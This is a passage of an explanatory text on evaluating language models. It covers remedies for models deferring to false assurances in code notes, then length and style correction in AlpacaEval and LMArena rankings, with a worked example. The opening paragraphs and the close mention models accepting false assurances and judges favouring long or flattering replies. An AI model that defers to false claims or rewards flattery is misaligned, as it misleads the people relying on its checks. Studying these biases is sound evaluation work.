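The second remedy looked like the best until Liu and Gao tested it on new code, which is a good reason to distrust any prompt tested only once. The third, a cognitive forcing function, did little here against false assurances. The fourth worked, but for a second model the gain was only 6 points and not significant.

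Some of that 12-point gain may be specific to the experiment. Accuracy was higher with the remedy than with true notes, which gave about 60%. False assurances appeared only where a check was missing, so a contradicted assurance also pointed the model to the flaw. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models defer more or less than people would. Separate checking is at least easier to arrange with models than with people, who can get bored and need to be paid for the extra time.

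### Adjusting scores for length and style

A developer can correct for a judge's known bias after collecting its verdicts, instead of improving the judge. Two public rankings of language models do this. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare each system's replies with those of a fixed baseline system. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, asks visitors to vote between two anonymous replies to their own prompt. Both kinds of judge tend to favour long replies, and headings, lists and bold type may also impress visitors.

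The correction adds a term to the choice formula:

log-odds of a win = difference in model strength + c × difference in style.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Fitting the model estimates both the strengths and the coefficient c, which measures how much style affects the verdict. AlpacaEval's version controls for length and the difficulty of each instruction. LMArena's *style control* covers length and formatting.

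Suppose that systems A and B compete many times, and that one reply is always one unit longer than the other. A wins 56% of the comparisons in which its reply is longer and 36% of those in which B's is. The log-odds are 0.24 and −0.58, so

strength + c = 0.24 and strength − c = −0.58.

Adding the equations gives a difference in strength of −0.17, and subtracting them gives c = 0.41. If the replies were equally long, A would win 46% of the time. But if A writes the longer reply in 90% of comparisons, its actual win rate is 54%. On LMArena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, A is 28 points ahead of B in the ordinary ranking and 29 points behind in the adjusted one.

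The estimate depends on the 10% of comparisons in which B wrote more. If A's reply had been one unit longer every time, these votes alone could not have separated length from strength, and the estimate would have depended on what could be inferred about c from other systems' comparisons. The formula also assumes that an extra unit of length has the same effect for every system and prompt, although a long answer may be welcome when a user wants tutoring and annoying when a user wants a phone number.

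Another approach is to compare only replies of nearly equal length. Yuan and colleagues did this when they tested whether people prefer replies that resemble human writing. They found a weak association across all replies, but it disappeared or reversed when they compared replies within 10 words of each other. Matching replies this way avoids assuming a particular formula for the effect of length, but it discards every pair with a large difference in length.

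### When length is quality

One objection to correcting for length is that longer replies may be better. The regression coefficient measures the association between length and winning but doesn't identify its cause. The correct date program, for example, is longer than the faulty one because it contains the century rule. If voters who know the rule prefer the program for that reason, the regression will still attribute part of its success to length and lower the score of a system that writes such programs. Correcting for formatting raises the same problem, since a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow.

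AlpacaEval's developers reported that adjusting for length brought their ranking closer to LMArena's ranking from human votes. This is good evidence that their AI judge had favoured length more than the voters did, so the adjustment made the judge imitate them better. It doesn't show that the adjusted scores measure quality better, because the voters may also favour length too much.

The unadjusted LMArena score is the better guide to which system visitors will choose, since they see the replies with headings and lists included. The adjusted score estimates what they would choose if the replies had the same style. Someone who wants to know which system understands more may prefer the adjusted score, but it still includes every unmeasured bias, such as a preference for confident or flattering replies.

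An experiment could show more than a regression. A tester could take one reply, have a model write a longer version with the same content, and ask people to vote between them. This would separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of content. To find out whether the longer version is better, the tester would also have to test how well people can use it. For example, the tester could give readers two equally correct date programs, one longer than the other, and ask them to work out how many days each gives February 1900.
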